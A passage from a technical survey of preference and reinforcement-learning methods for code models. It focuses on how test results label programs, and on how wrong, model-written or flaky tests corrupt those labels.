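The problem is worse when the rollout is a software agent's work on a whole project. The agent opens files, edits them and runs commands, and the test result arrives only at the end. Rollouts in the data that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected for *SEAlign* averaged nearly 20,000 tokens. A failed rollout may contain dozens of sensible actions and one that caused the failure.

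They sampled rollouts from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on 186 repair tasks and kept 3,168, of which 677 succeeded. For each task, they merged rollouts that began with the same actions into a tree that branches where their actions differ. Each action's score is the share of rollouts containing it that succeeded. When two actions followed the same history and their scores differed by more than 0.5, they paired the higher-scoring action as chosen with the other as rejected, which gave 983 pairs. Each pair ends at these actions, so it contains no shared ending that training could penalize.

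The researchers ran SFT on successful rollouts, then DPO on the action pairs. They report results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench.

| Training | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| DPO on whole rollouts | 5.3% |
| DPO on single actions, without SFT | 10.7% |
| SFT only | 13.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on single actions | 17.7% |

The model trained on pairs of single actions solved about 37 more tasks than the one trained on pairs of whole rollouts, the largest effect of finer labels in any of these experiments. If the whole-rollout run also began with SFT, as the full method does, then training on those pairs undid most of the improvement from SFT.

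The scores behind the pairs are rough, however. With about 17 rollouts per task, many branches must contain only one or two, so a single lucky success can make an action look critical. The rollouts also came from models of different ability, so an action may score well because a stronger model took it and then did everything else right.

Much of the gain came from learning to operate the agent software. The share of attempts that changed no code fell from 50.3 to 17.0 percent, and the share stuck repeating an action fell from 35 to 22 percent. With another agent framework, AutoCodeRover, the trained model resolved only 5.7 percent of tasks, up from 2.0.

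### Testing each function separately

Target-DPO, StructureCoder and SEAlign all rely on the result of a complete test run and change only where that result applies. STEP-KTODER, which Nechnech and colleagues published in August 2026, adds new test results for the parts. It builds on KTO, so it needs no pairs. The data pipeline has four stages:

1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger model, rewrites each reference solution as several functions. The researchers keep the rewrite only if it still passes the original suite.
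2. The same model proposes four to six inputs for each function. Running the reference version of the function supplies the expected outputs.
3. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions, leaving names and descriptions, and the model they are training fills them in several times.
4. The original suite labels each whole program. To label a function, they insert it into the reference program, so that errors in other functions can't affect the result, and run its own tests.

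The training loss adds a term for the functions to the ordinary KTO loss:

L = L(KTO) + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − vᵢ)

Here n is the number of functions in the program. For a function that passes its tests, vᵢ is σ(β(rᵢ − z)), and for one that fails, it is σ(β(z − rᵢ)). The ratio rᵢ is KTO's log-probability ratio summed over the tokens of function i alone, and z is a reference point like KTO's. A function without a valid test adds nothing to the sum. The researchers set λ to 1 and use plain KTO for programs with fewer than two labeled functions.

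The new term tends to weaken the effect of the program's label rather than override it. Suppose a failing program has three functions, one of them faulty. At the first step of training, KTO pushes every token down with the same strength, say 1. The function term pushes the two correct functions up by 1/3 and the faulty one down by 1/3. The net push is therefore downward for all three, with strength 2/3 for the correct functions and 4/3 for the faulty one. By the same arithmetic, a faulty function in a passing program still gets a net upward push, but a weaker one than the other functions get.

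To check whether the labels identify the real faults, Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions, replaced the functions marked faulty with the reference versions, and reran the original test suite. This fixed 74.9 percent of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions fixed 32.9 percent, and replacing functions marked correct fixed 1.2 percent. In the programs that still failed after the functions marked faulty were replaced, some of the fault presumably lay in functions that had no tests or whose tests didn't expose it.

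Having a language model read the code was a poor substitute for running it. GPT-5.4 mini, shown each function and its tests, agreed with the actual result for 94.1 percent of failing functions but only 52.2 percent of passing ones. When Nechnech and colleagues trained on GPT-5.4 mini's labels, the score on BigCodeBench-Hard fell to 0.095, below the 0.115 that KTO reached without function labels.

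### Wrong functions in passing programs

Some of the new function-level labels contradict the old program-level ones. The training data for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct contained 1,397 conflicts in which the program passed the suite but one of its functions failed its own tests. A developer might discard such labels as noise. Nechnech and colleagues tried both keeping and discarding them with this model, and measured the results in pass@1.

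| Training | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.115 | 0.116 |
| STEP-KTODER, conflicting labels masked | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| STEP-KTODER, conflicting labels kept | 0.128 | 0.127 |

Masking the conflicts removes nearly all of the benefit. The researchers argue that a function label mostly repeats the program's label when the two agree, but gives the model information the test suite could not when they disagree. They also count a failing program as a conflict when all of its labeled functions pass, and the experiment does not separate the two kinds.

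If the masked run removed only these two kinds of conflict, it still protected the correct functions in ordinary failing programs. That protection was the original reason for finer labels, but here it barely improved KTO. The benefit of finer labels would then come from finding faults in programs that passed.

These differences are small, though. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 tasks, according to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), so 0.128 is 19 solved tasks and 0.115 is 17. The LiveCodeBench scores fit a set of 268 problems. On that basis, the main results for all four models that Nechnech and colleagues trained look like this:

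| Problems solved | BigCodeBench-Hard, KTO | BigCodeBench-Hard, STEP-KTODER | LiveCodeBench, KTO | LiveCodeBench, STEP-KTODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 9 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 17 | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 18 | 19 | 34 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23 | 24 | 37 | 38 |

The paper reports the second row as relative improvements of 11.3 and 9.5 percent, which sounds like more than two and three problems.

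To check whether chance explained the difference, Nechnech and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds. On BigCodeBench-Hard, KTO averaged 0.113 and STEP-KTODER averaged 0.128. On LiveCodeBench, they averaged 0.109 and 0.123. STEP-KTODER scored higher in all three matched comparisons on both benchmarks, so luck in training is unlikely to explain its advantage.

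But every run used the same problems, so we can't tell from new seeds whether the advantage would hold on others. Results on the full BigCodeBench give some reason for doubt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) describes the Hard set as the most difficult 148 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. Across the three seeds, the average on the full set rose only from 0.364 to 0.365, or about one task. If the Hard set gained two tasks, the other 992 showed no net gain. The benefit may be limited to hard problems, which are more likely to need several functions, but two tasks are weak evidence for that. The researchers also ran the experiment with masked conflicts only once.

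The same paper reports training these four models on Target-DPO's 59,000 pairs. LiveCodeBench scores rose for two models and fell for the other two, including a drop from 0.052 to 0.019 for the smallest. These results come from a paper on a competing method, and the training used a much lower learning rate than Wu and colleagues did and updated only a small set of added weights. The results still fit the view that Target-DPO's largest gains came from teaching a base model to follow instructions.

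### New tests against overfitting, and their own errors

Restricting the loss to the lines that differ does not protect against a weak test suite. When the false positive B is chosen over C, the missing `set` is one of the differences, so a localized loss would still teach the model to leave it out. SEAlign has the same weakness, because an incorrect patch that passes the tests raises the score of every action leading to it.

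Function tests can catch some of these cases because they give a function inputs that the whole program's suite never sends it. In one APPS problem about scheduling tasks, a function should return the larger of two numbers, one of which is the total number of tasks. A model's version left that number out, so its answer was too small whenever there were many different tasks. The program passed the suite, but the function failed its own tests. Such tests help only when the error is in a function that the reference solution also has. A single-step program such as B has no parts to test separately.

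The extra tests also introduce errors. They sometimes fail code for lacking behavior that the full task never requires, and the labels they produce can depend on the surrounding code. When Nechnech and colleagues tested functions inside the model's own program instead of the reference program, 10.6 percent of the labels changed.

Missing or weak tests cause the opposite error. About 17 percent of the functions that could be tested had no valid test. In a problem about matching pairs of shoes, the only remaining test for one function used an empty input. Both functions in a wrong program therefore counted as correct, and only the label from the full test suite recorded the failure. Training on function labels alone did slightly worse than KTO on BigCodeBench-Hard and LiveCodeBench.

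The researchers measured how much the tests miss by making small changes to the reference functions, such as reversing a comparison or altering a constant. The tests rejected 92.6 percent of the 27,958 altered versions and passed the other 7.4 percent. They may miss a larger share of the mistakes that models actually make, which can be harder to catch than a reversed comparison.

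## What if the tests were written by a model and some are wrong?

Models often write the tests for whole programs too. Many training instructions are plain requests in English, sometimes with a sample answer but without tests. Contest problems come with tests, but the supply is limited. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, started from TACO's 25,433 problems and kept only the 6,318 that had at least 50 tests and a submitted solution that passed them all. A model can write tests for any task at low cost. Zhang, Li and colleagues spent about 80 dollars generating all of CodeDPO's tasks, programs and tests.

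But a model writing a test has to supply the expected answer, which means solving the task for that input. In the second-largest-value example, A and B tied until adding the test `[3,3,1]` with the answer 1 produced the useful pair A over B. If the model counts the repeated 3 twice and writes 3 as the answer, A fails, B passes every test, and the pair becomes B over A, which is worse than a tie.

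A wrong answer in a test reverses a pair only if some wrong program gives the same answer, which is likely when the same model writes both the programs and the tests. If the model had written 7, A and B would both fail, and under the all-tests rule the problem would yield no pair. More data is lost this way as the number of tests grows. If each of 15 tests has an independent 5 percent chance of a wrong answer, a correct program passes all 15 only 46 percent of the time.

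A model's own tests can be unreliable. In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a training set whose responses StarCoder2-15B had generated and selected using its own tests. They checked the responses with tests from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a 236-billion-parameter model, and found only 48 percent correct. The larger model's tests also contain errors, so the true share could be higher or lower.

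### Checking tests against a solution

Nechnech and colleagues checked their generated function tests against a trusted reference solution. In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues did not use the sample solutions that came with their instructions, so that the method would also work without them. They kept GPT-4's tests only if GPT-4's own solution passed them. About 64 percent of the responses passed this filter for OSS-Instruct, 46 percent for ShareGPT and 42 percent for Evol-Instruct, where the instructions are less clear.

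This check removes tests that contradict the solution, including some correct tests that GPT-4 wrote alongside a wrong solution. It can't detect a misreading that affects both the solution and the tests. If GPT-4 misreads the problem and counts repeated values separately, it writes B as its solution and 3 as the answer for `[3,3,1]`, and the two agree. GPT-4's solution and tests contradicted each other in more than half of its Evol-Instruct responses, so some of the rest probably contain the same mistake in both.

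Zhang, Diao and colleagues also dropped every instruction for which none of the sampled programs passed. This removes most tests whose expected answer no program gives. After both filters, the tests most likely to do harm are those where GPT-4 and the model being trained made the same mistake. This presumably happens less often with two different models than with one model writing both the tests and the programs, which is a reason to get the tests from another source. The main experiments include no run without the first filter, so they don't show how much it helps.

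### Scoring programs and tests by each other

CodeDPO uses no reference solution. Zhang, Li and colleagues assume that a program is more likely to be right if it passes reliable tests, and that a test is more likely to be reliable if good programs pass it. The definition is circular, but repeated calculation can still produce a ranking, as it does in PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages. Every program c and every test t starts with a score S of 1. Each round then updates both kinds of score:

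new S(c) = (1 − d) · S(c) + d · (sum of S(t) over the tests that c passes)

new S(t) = (1 − d) · S(t) + d · (sum of S(c) over the programs that pass t)

The constant d, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old score each round replaces.

The paper illustrates this with three programs and three tests, which we can make concrete using the second-largest-value task. Programs A and B are the same as before, F returns the largest value, and the expected answer in the third test is wrong.

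| Program | `[1,2,3]` → 2 | `[3,3,1]` → 1 | `[5,1]` → 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail |
| B | pass | fail | fail |
| F | fail | fail | pass |

The all-tests rule gives no pairs here because one test expects a wrong answer, so even the correct program fails it. Counting passed tests puts A first but ties B with F. This example of mutual scoring uses d = 0.5 and updates the tests first. In round 1, two programs pass the first test, so its score becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.5, while the other tests stay at 1. Program A passes the first two tests, so its score becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 1) = 1.75.

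| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test `[1,2,3]` → 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Test `[3,3,1]` → 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.375 |
| Test `[5,1]` → 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Program A | 1 | 1.75 | 2.6875 |
| Program B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Program F | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B and F each pass one test, but B now ranks higher because A passes the same test. The wrong test ends with the lowest score of the three. (These figures follow the published code, which uses the new test scores to update the programs. If both formulas use the previous round's scores, as the paper prints them, A reaches 2 and B 1.25, in the same order.)

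In the real pipeline, Zhang, Li and colleagues used 15 programs and 15 tests per problem, ten rounds and d = 0.85. On HumanEval, they compared the resulting order with results on the benchmark's own tests. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.86 for mutual scoring, 0.77 for counting passed tests and 0.61 for the all-tests rule. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.805, 0.725 and 0.611 respectively.

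They then trained models on pairs built in each way. The table shows pass@1 percentages on HumanEval, then HumanEval+. CodeT is an older method that groups programs passing the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass.

| How the pairs were built | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Phi-2 | MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pair training | 31.5 / 28.7 | 48.8 / 46.3 | 73.2 / 68.3 |
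| Random pairs | 21.3 / 18.3 | 22.6 / 18.9 | not tested |
| All-tests rule | 34.8 / 29.9 | 49.4 / 48.2 | 76.2 / 68.9 |
| Most against fewest tests passed | 37.2 / 31.1 | 50.6 / 49.4 | 78.7 / 70.7 |
| CodeT score | not tested | not tested | 76.2 / 72.0 |
| Mutual scoring | 42.1 / 38.0 | 57.3 / 51.8 | 83.5 / 76.2 |

For all three models, the scores after training follow the same order as the rank correlations. The smallest model solves about eight more HumanEval problems when trained with mutual scoring than with counting, and the difference is similar for the other two. On MBPP, the advantage of mutual scoring is less consistent. For Phi-2, the all-tests rule scored 69.2 percent and mutual scoring 69.1.

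Some of the lead may come from having more pairs rather than better ones. The all-tests rule yields no pairs for a problem if every program fails one wrong test, and counting produces more ties than a continuous score does, but Zhang, Li and colleagues don't report how many pairs each rule yielded. When they trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on half of CodeDPO's data, it scored 36.6 and 31.7 percent, almost the same as with counting. If counting left only half as many usable pairs, that alone could account for the difference. Comparing the rules with equal numbers of pairs would settle this.

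### When programs and tests share a mistake

Mutual scoring rewards agreement, which indicates correctness only if wrong programs and wrong tests disagree with one another. Suppose the model often mistakenly counts repeated values separately. It writes A, B and a third program, B′, which returns `heapq.nlargest(2, xs)[1]` and so makes the same mistake as B. It also writes five tests, two of which contain it.

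| Test | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[4,4,1]` → 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| `[7,7,2]` → 2 | pass | fail | fail |
| `[9,9,5]` → 5 | pass | fail | fail |
| `[3,3,1]` → 3 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass |
| `[5,5,2]` → 5 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass |

Most of the tests are right, and counting passes ranks A first, three to two. With d = 0.5, mutual scoring ties all three programs at 2 after one round. After the second round, A has 3.25 and the two wrong programs have 3.75 each. Each wrong test gets credit from two programs and each right test from only one, so the two wrong tests end up outweighing the three right ones. With CodeDPO's own settings, B's score after ten rounds is about twelve times A's, and the pipeline would label B as preferred over A.

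When two groups of programs have no passed tests in common, as here, the group with more passes in the table eventually ranks higher. A has three passes, and B and B′ together have four. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, which gives the same totals, so it also ranks B and B′ above A. Real suites would also include tests without repeated values, which every program passes, but those don't help separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

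More sampling doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time. The correlation between agreement and true correctness was 0.74 with 5 programs and 5 tests per problem, 0.860 with 15 of each, and 0.861 with 50 of each. HumanEval is also a favorable benchmark for this measurement because its problems are short. A capable model probably gets most of them right, so the majority is usually correct. Agreement is much weaker evidence on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

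### Joining a program to its test

Liu and colleagues limit the damage from a wrong test by making the test part of the training item. The model writes several programs and tests for each instruction, and every program runs on every test. DSTC then makes four selections:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the one that the fewest programs pass, among those that the chosen program passes.
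3. The rejected test is the one that the most programs pass, among those that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests, among those that fail the rejected test.

In each item, a short sentence links the program to its test and states that the code should satisfy the assertions that follow. The code satisfies them in the chosen item and fails them in the rejected item. This is true even if the test's expected answer is wrong, so the label is accurate for the item as a whole.

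For the first table, with A, B and F, DSTC prefers A with `[3,3,1]` → 1 to F with `[1,2,3]` → 2, and the wrong test plays no part. In the second table, A is the chosen program because it passes the most tests. It is also the rejected program, because it is the only one that fails the most widely passed test, which is one of the wrong ones. Both items in the pair begin with the same code, which cancels out of the DPO loss, so the pair teaches the model to prefer a right test to a wrong one, which is harmless and perhaps useful. Two more wrong tests of the same kind would make B or B′ the chosen program and leave A as the rejected one.

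Liu and colleagues again used DeepSeek-Coder-V2's tests to judge the pairs. With DSTC, 51.9 percent of chosen programs and 16.7 percent of rejected ones were correct, compared with 45.1 and 23.1 percent without it. The chosen program was right and the rejected one wrong in 36.9 percent of DSTC's pairs, up from 26.2. (The paper's text describes 36.9 percent as the share of ties, which contradicts the definition given with the results.)

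These figures also give the share of reversed pairs, in which the chosen program was wrong and the rejected one was correct. The share of chosen programs that are correct minus the share of rejected programs that are correct equals the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed ones. For DSTC, that difference is 51.9 − 16.7, or 35.2 points. Since 36.9 percent of its pairs were correctly ordered, 1.7 percent were reversed, compared with 4.2 percent without DSTC. In about 46 percent of DSTC's pairs, both programs were wrong. Self-written tests therefore seem to produce many pairs in which both programs are correct or both are wrong, and few reversed pairs, though DeepSeek-Coder-V2 would miss some reversals if it makes the same mistakes as StarCoder2.

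The table shows pass@1 in percent for StarCoder2-15B-Instruct. The last column averages these four scores with four from BigCodeBench.

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 62.2 | 75.2 | 60.9 | 47.5 |
| Plain DPO | 70.1 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 62.2 | 47.8 |
| DPO with DSTC | 74.4 | 66.5 | 76.4 | 61.9 | 49.2 |
| DPO with DSTC, programs and tests not joined | 72.0 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 48.7 |
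| DPO with DSTC, no selection step | 71.3 | 62.2 | 75.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 |
| Plain KTO | 62.8 | 54.3 | 74.9 | 61.2 | 45.2 |
| KTO with DSTC | 73.8 | 66.5 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 49.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both parts of DSTC are necessary. The evidence is better for selection, since removing it lowered seven of the eight scores. Removing joining lowered four, raised three and left one unchanged. Plain KTO lowered HumanEval the most, by 9.2 points, compared with 1.9 for plain DPO. One run can't establish a pattern, but the result fits the fact that KTO doesn't contrast programs written for the same problem. If the tests label a wrong program good, KTO trains the model directly toward it, whereas DPO, given a pair of equally wrong programs, trains the model toward one and away from the other.

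### Judging a test by the other tests

CodeDPO rates a test as more reliable when more programs pass it, while DSTC, in selecting its chosen item, favors a test that few programs pass. In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a test matters only if it separates correct programs from wrong ones. They define its discriminative power, δ, as the probability that a correct program passes it minus the probability that a wrong program does. A test that every program passes has a δ of 0. A test with a wrong expected answer usually has a negative δ, but δ can be positive if a small share of correct programs happen to pass and an even smaller share of wrong ones do.

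Nobody can compute δ without knowing which programs are correct, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from the pass/fail table. They set one test aside, rank the programs by how many of the other tests they pass, and take a random program that passes the held-out test and a random one that fails it. Let G be the chance that the passing program ranks higher, counting ties as half. They prove that on average

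G − 1/2 = k · (R − 1/2) · δ

where R is the chance that the other tests rank a correct program above a wrong one, and k is a positive number that depends on how many programs are correct and how many pass the test. If the other tests do better than chance, R is above 1/2 and the sign of G − 1/2 reveals whether the test is helpful or misleading. The simpler version of ACES then ignores the misleading tests and gives the others weights proportional to their estimated δ.

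If the other tests do worse than chance, the sign flips and the helpful tests look misleading. ACES therefore needs the average test to favor correct programs by some margin. Sun and colleagues tested this condition with about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Among problems with both right and wrong programs, the condition failed on 17 percent in HumanEval, 18 percent in HumanEval+ and 29 percent in MBPP. Smaller suites need a larger margin. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the average δ must exceed 2√(ln 2 / m) for m tests, which is 0.07 for 500 tests and 0.43 for the 15 that CodeDPO uses.

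The proof also assumes that, once a program's correctness is known, its results on different tests are independent. B and B′ violate this assumption because they fail the same tests for the same reason. In the five-test table, ACES gives every test a weight of 0 and leaves the three programs tied. This is better than mutual scoring, which ranks B first, but worse than simple counting.

Sun and colleagues used ACES to pick one program from many. On HumanEval, a random program was correct on 68.4 percent of problems, the one that passed the most tests on 80.5 percent, and the one ranked first by the stronger version of ACES, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and uses different settings for different benchmarks, on 84.2 percent. On harder LeetCode problems, counting passes could be worse than choosing at random. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, a random program was correct 20.7 percent of the time,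 the one that passed the most tests 17.1 percent, and the one picked by the simpler version of ACES 25.0 percent. A pipeline that builds pairs by counting passes on such problems would often choose the wrong program. None of these experiments used ACES to build training pairs, and a good rule for picking a program doesn't always make good pairs, as Cieślak and Łubiński found with engine designs.

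### When counting passes is reliable

Xu, Zhang and colleagues work out when the program with the most passes is likely to be correct. Let w be the share of generated tests with a wrong expected answer. Let c be the chance that a test has the right answer and also makes a given wrong program fail, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. Each test that catches the wrong program puts the correct one a point ahead. A wrong test can take a point away, but only if the wrong program gives the same wrong answer. Over K tests, the correct program's expected lead is at least K(c − w). If c is greater than w and the tests are independent, the chance of picking a wrong program from N candidates, at least one of them correct, is at most

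(N − 1) · exp( −K(c − w)² / 2 )

The bound falls quickly as K grows, but it is useful only with many tests. With 16 candidates, c = 0.3 and w = 0.1, it takes 286 tests to bring the bound on the chance of a mistake below 5 percent. With 16 tests, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. If c is less than w, adding tests may not help.

Experiments show how much this depends on test quality. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 5.6 percent of TACO problems with one attempt, and only 5.8 percent when it used 16 of its own tests to choose among 16 attempts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model to write both tests and programs. They first rewarded any new test that agreed with a reference solution, which lowers w, and later only tests that also made a specific wrong program fail, which raises c. The trained model solved 12.3 percent with one attempt and 20.5 percent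 when it used its own tests to choose. When trained only to write programs, it solved 11.2 percent with one attempt and 11.9 percent using its own tests, so a model can get better at programming while its tests remain almost useless for choosing among its programs.

A few trusted tests can be better than many generated ones for choosing correct solutions. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained seven-billion-parameter version of the model solved 28.6 percent of problems with one attempt. Choosing among 32 attempts with 32 generated tests raised this to 43.0 percent. Using the public tests that come with the problems instead, fewer than three each on average, raised it to 46.0 percent, and using both kinds together raised it to 46.2 percent. Training a model to write better tests narrows that gap, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues' method needs a verified solution to every training problem. They tested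 it only on contest problems, so it is unclear whether such a model would write accurate tests for open-ended instructions, where they are most needed.

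## How much do flaky tests and random labelling errors matter?

A test with the right expected answer can still mislabel a program if the test is flaky, meaning that it can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Flaky tests matter most for software agents, which train on real projects with large test suites. Short functions like those in the second-largest-value task normally give the same result on every run.

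*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes three sources of flakiness in agent training tasks. Some tests depend on the clock, a random seed or the order in which the tests run. Order matters when tests share state, such as a file that one test leaves behind and another needs. Other tests depend on the network, such as an outside service that changes. The rest depend on timing inside the machine, where two processes may finish in either order. Time limits have a similar effect because a correct but slow program may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

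Sometimes the program itself behaves randomly. For example, Python can list the strings in a set in a different order on each run. Suppose the task is to return the distinct words in a list, in any order, and the test expects exactly `['a', 'b']`. The program `list(set(words))` is correct but fails on some runs. If the task instead asks for alphabetical order, the same program is wrong but passes on some runs. Clock and network problems mostly produce false negatives, because a dropped connection rarely makes a wrong program print the right answer.

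### How dataset builders filter flaky tests

Builders usually run the reference solution several times and drop tasks whose results change between runs. Li, Wang and colleagues ran it three times, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders. They dropped 166 of 2,438 candidate tasks (6.8 percent) from SWE-Gym and 9.4 percent from SWE-rebench, two collections of repair tasks from open-source projects. They also froze the versions of all software packages and recorded web responses to replay during training.

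*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) also required three matching runs for its 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) has the same rule and also requires the software environment to build three times in a row. *SWE-sweep* (2026) uses ten runs. It deletes any of the project's existing tests that fails even once, but drops the whole task if any of the hidden tests that check the repair fails.

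Running a suite three times catches severe flakiness better than mild flakiness. If a suite wrongly fails the reference solution on a share q of runs, the probability that all three results agree is (1 − q)³ + q³. That is 97 percent for q = 0.01, 73 percent for q = 0.1 and 25 percent for q = 0.5. Most flaky suites that pass this check therefore mislabel few programs. Requiring ten clean runs is much stricter, since a suite with q = 0.1 would pass only 35 percent of the time.

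Rerunning tests more times on one machine can still miss flaky ones. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) tried to reproduce 137 known flaky tests on different hardware, and only 49 gave different results across 100 reruns. A second technique raised the total to 62, and 61 of the remaining 75 passed every time. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that flakiness depends on the environment and is not a fixed property of a test's code. A task that looked stable to its builder could become flaky on a training cluster where many rollouts compete for processor time. The filters also run only the reference solution, so they can miss a test that is flaky only for a slower program.

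### Why longer suites lose correct programs

The all-tests rule can turn a small error rate per test into a large one per program. If each of 100 tests has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly failing a correct program, the program passes them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. But longer suites also catch more mistakes. The table also includes an incorrect program that each test has a 5 percent chance of catching.

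| Tests in the suite | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 54.1% | 36.3 |
| 30 | 74.0% | 15.9% | 58.1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 4.7% | 55.8 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.2% | 36.4 |

The difference peaks at about 35 tests. Suites of 10 and 100 tests separate the two programs about equally well by this measure, but the short suite accepts the wrong program more than half the time, while the long one rejects the correct program almost two thirds of the time.

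Assuming that every test fails at random 1 percent of the time is probably far too pessimistic. A suite of 100 such tests would give three clean runs in a row only 5 percent of the time, whereas 93 percent of the SWE-Gym candidates gave matching results in all three runs. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) reports that when each test suite was run 30 times, only 7 of 2,162 saved project versions (0.32 percent) failed intermittently, though one of those failed 5 of its 30 runs.

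Flaky tests may also fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) investigates this pattern in Java projects. If one dropped connection makes all 100 tests fail on 1 percent of runs, a correct program passes 99 percent of the time, even though each test has the same failure rate as before. Flakiness is therefore more likely to make the labels unreliable on a few problems than to remove most correct programs from every problem.

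### Which run should decide the label?

A developer who reruns a test suite needs a rule for conflicting results. Suppose a correct program passes 90 percent of its runs, a wrong one passes 10 percent, and the errors are independent from run to run.

| Label the program as passing if it passes | Correct program labeled passing | Wrong program labeled passing |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 90% | 10% |
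| Any of three runs | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

A majority vote improves both columns here, but it lowers accuracy when a correct program fails most of its runs. With the suite of 100 flaky tests, a correct program passes a single run 37 percent of the time and at least two of three runs only 30 percent of the time. Accepting a program that passes every test in any one of the three runs raises the acceptance rate to 75 percent.

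Rerunning only the failed tests is better, since a correct program fails just one per run on average. If a test counts as passed when any of three tries succeeds, the correct program passes all 100 tests 99.99 percent of the time. However, wrong programs that behave randomly also get more chances to pass. If the unsorted word list passes half its runs, it passes at least one of three tries 88 percent of the time. Reruns also don't help detect a wrong program that passes every time because no test covers its mistake.

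Because pair training does not require using every program, a developer can also choose only programs that pass all three runs, reject only those that fail all three, and leave out the rest. With the rates in the table, about 73 percent of programs then get the right label and 0.1 percent get the wrong one. This triples the amount of testing and, like any rerun rule, works only for errors that vary between runs.

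### From wrong labels to bad pairs

Suppose 30 percent of sampled programs are correct, and the suite passes 95 percent of correct programs and 10 percent of wrong ones. Passing programs make up 35.5 percent of the sample (28.5 correct and 7 wrong), so 80 percent of them are correct. Of the failing programs, 98 percent are wrong. Pairing a random passing program with a random failing one ranks a correct program above a wrong one 78 percent of the time. In 19 percent of pairs both are wrong, in 2 percent both are correct, and in 0.5 percent a wrong program ranks above a correct one.

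Most bad pairs therefore prefer one wrong program to another. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Right order | Both wrong | Both correct | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 78.4% | 19.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Flaky tests: only 80% of correct programs pass | 70.7% | 20.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Better tests: only 5% of wrong programs pass | 87.1% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
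| Hard problem: only 5% of programs are correct | 33.2% | 66.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

If flaky tests reject another 15 percent of correct programs, the share of right pairs falls by about 8 points. Cutting the false-positive rate in half, by only 5 points, raises that share by about 9 points. The difficulty of the problem matters even more. With the same suite, two thirds of the pairs on the hard problem contain no correct program, because there are so many wrong programs that the small share that pass the tests outnumber the few correct ones.

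### How much noise does reinforcement learning tolerate?

Most controlled evidence on random errors comes from reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze GRPO with a verifier that makes random mistakes. They find that the direction of learning depends on

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

where the first term is the share of correct programs that pass and the second is the share of wrong programs that pass. Write w for the model's probability of producing a wrong program and s for the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their analysis, w falls at a speed proportional to J · w²(1 − w)² / s. If J is positive the model improves, if it is 0 the model drifts, and if it is negative the model gets worse. The paper's title refers to the prediction that noise with a positive J changes only the rate of learning and not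 where it ends.

To test the effect of random labelling errors, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed the pass and fail labels. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of 594 separate problems. The scores below are averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
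| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

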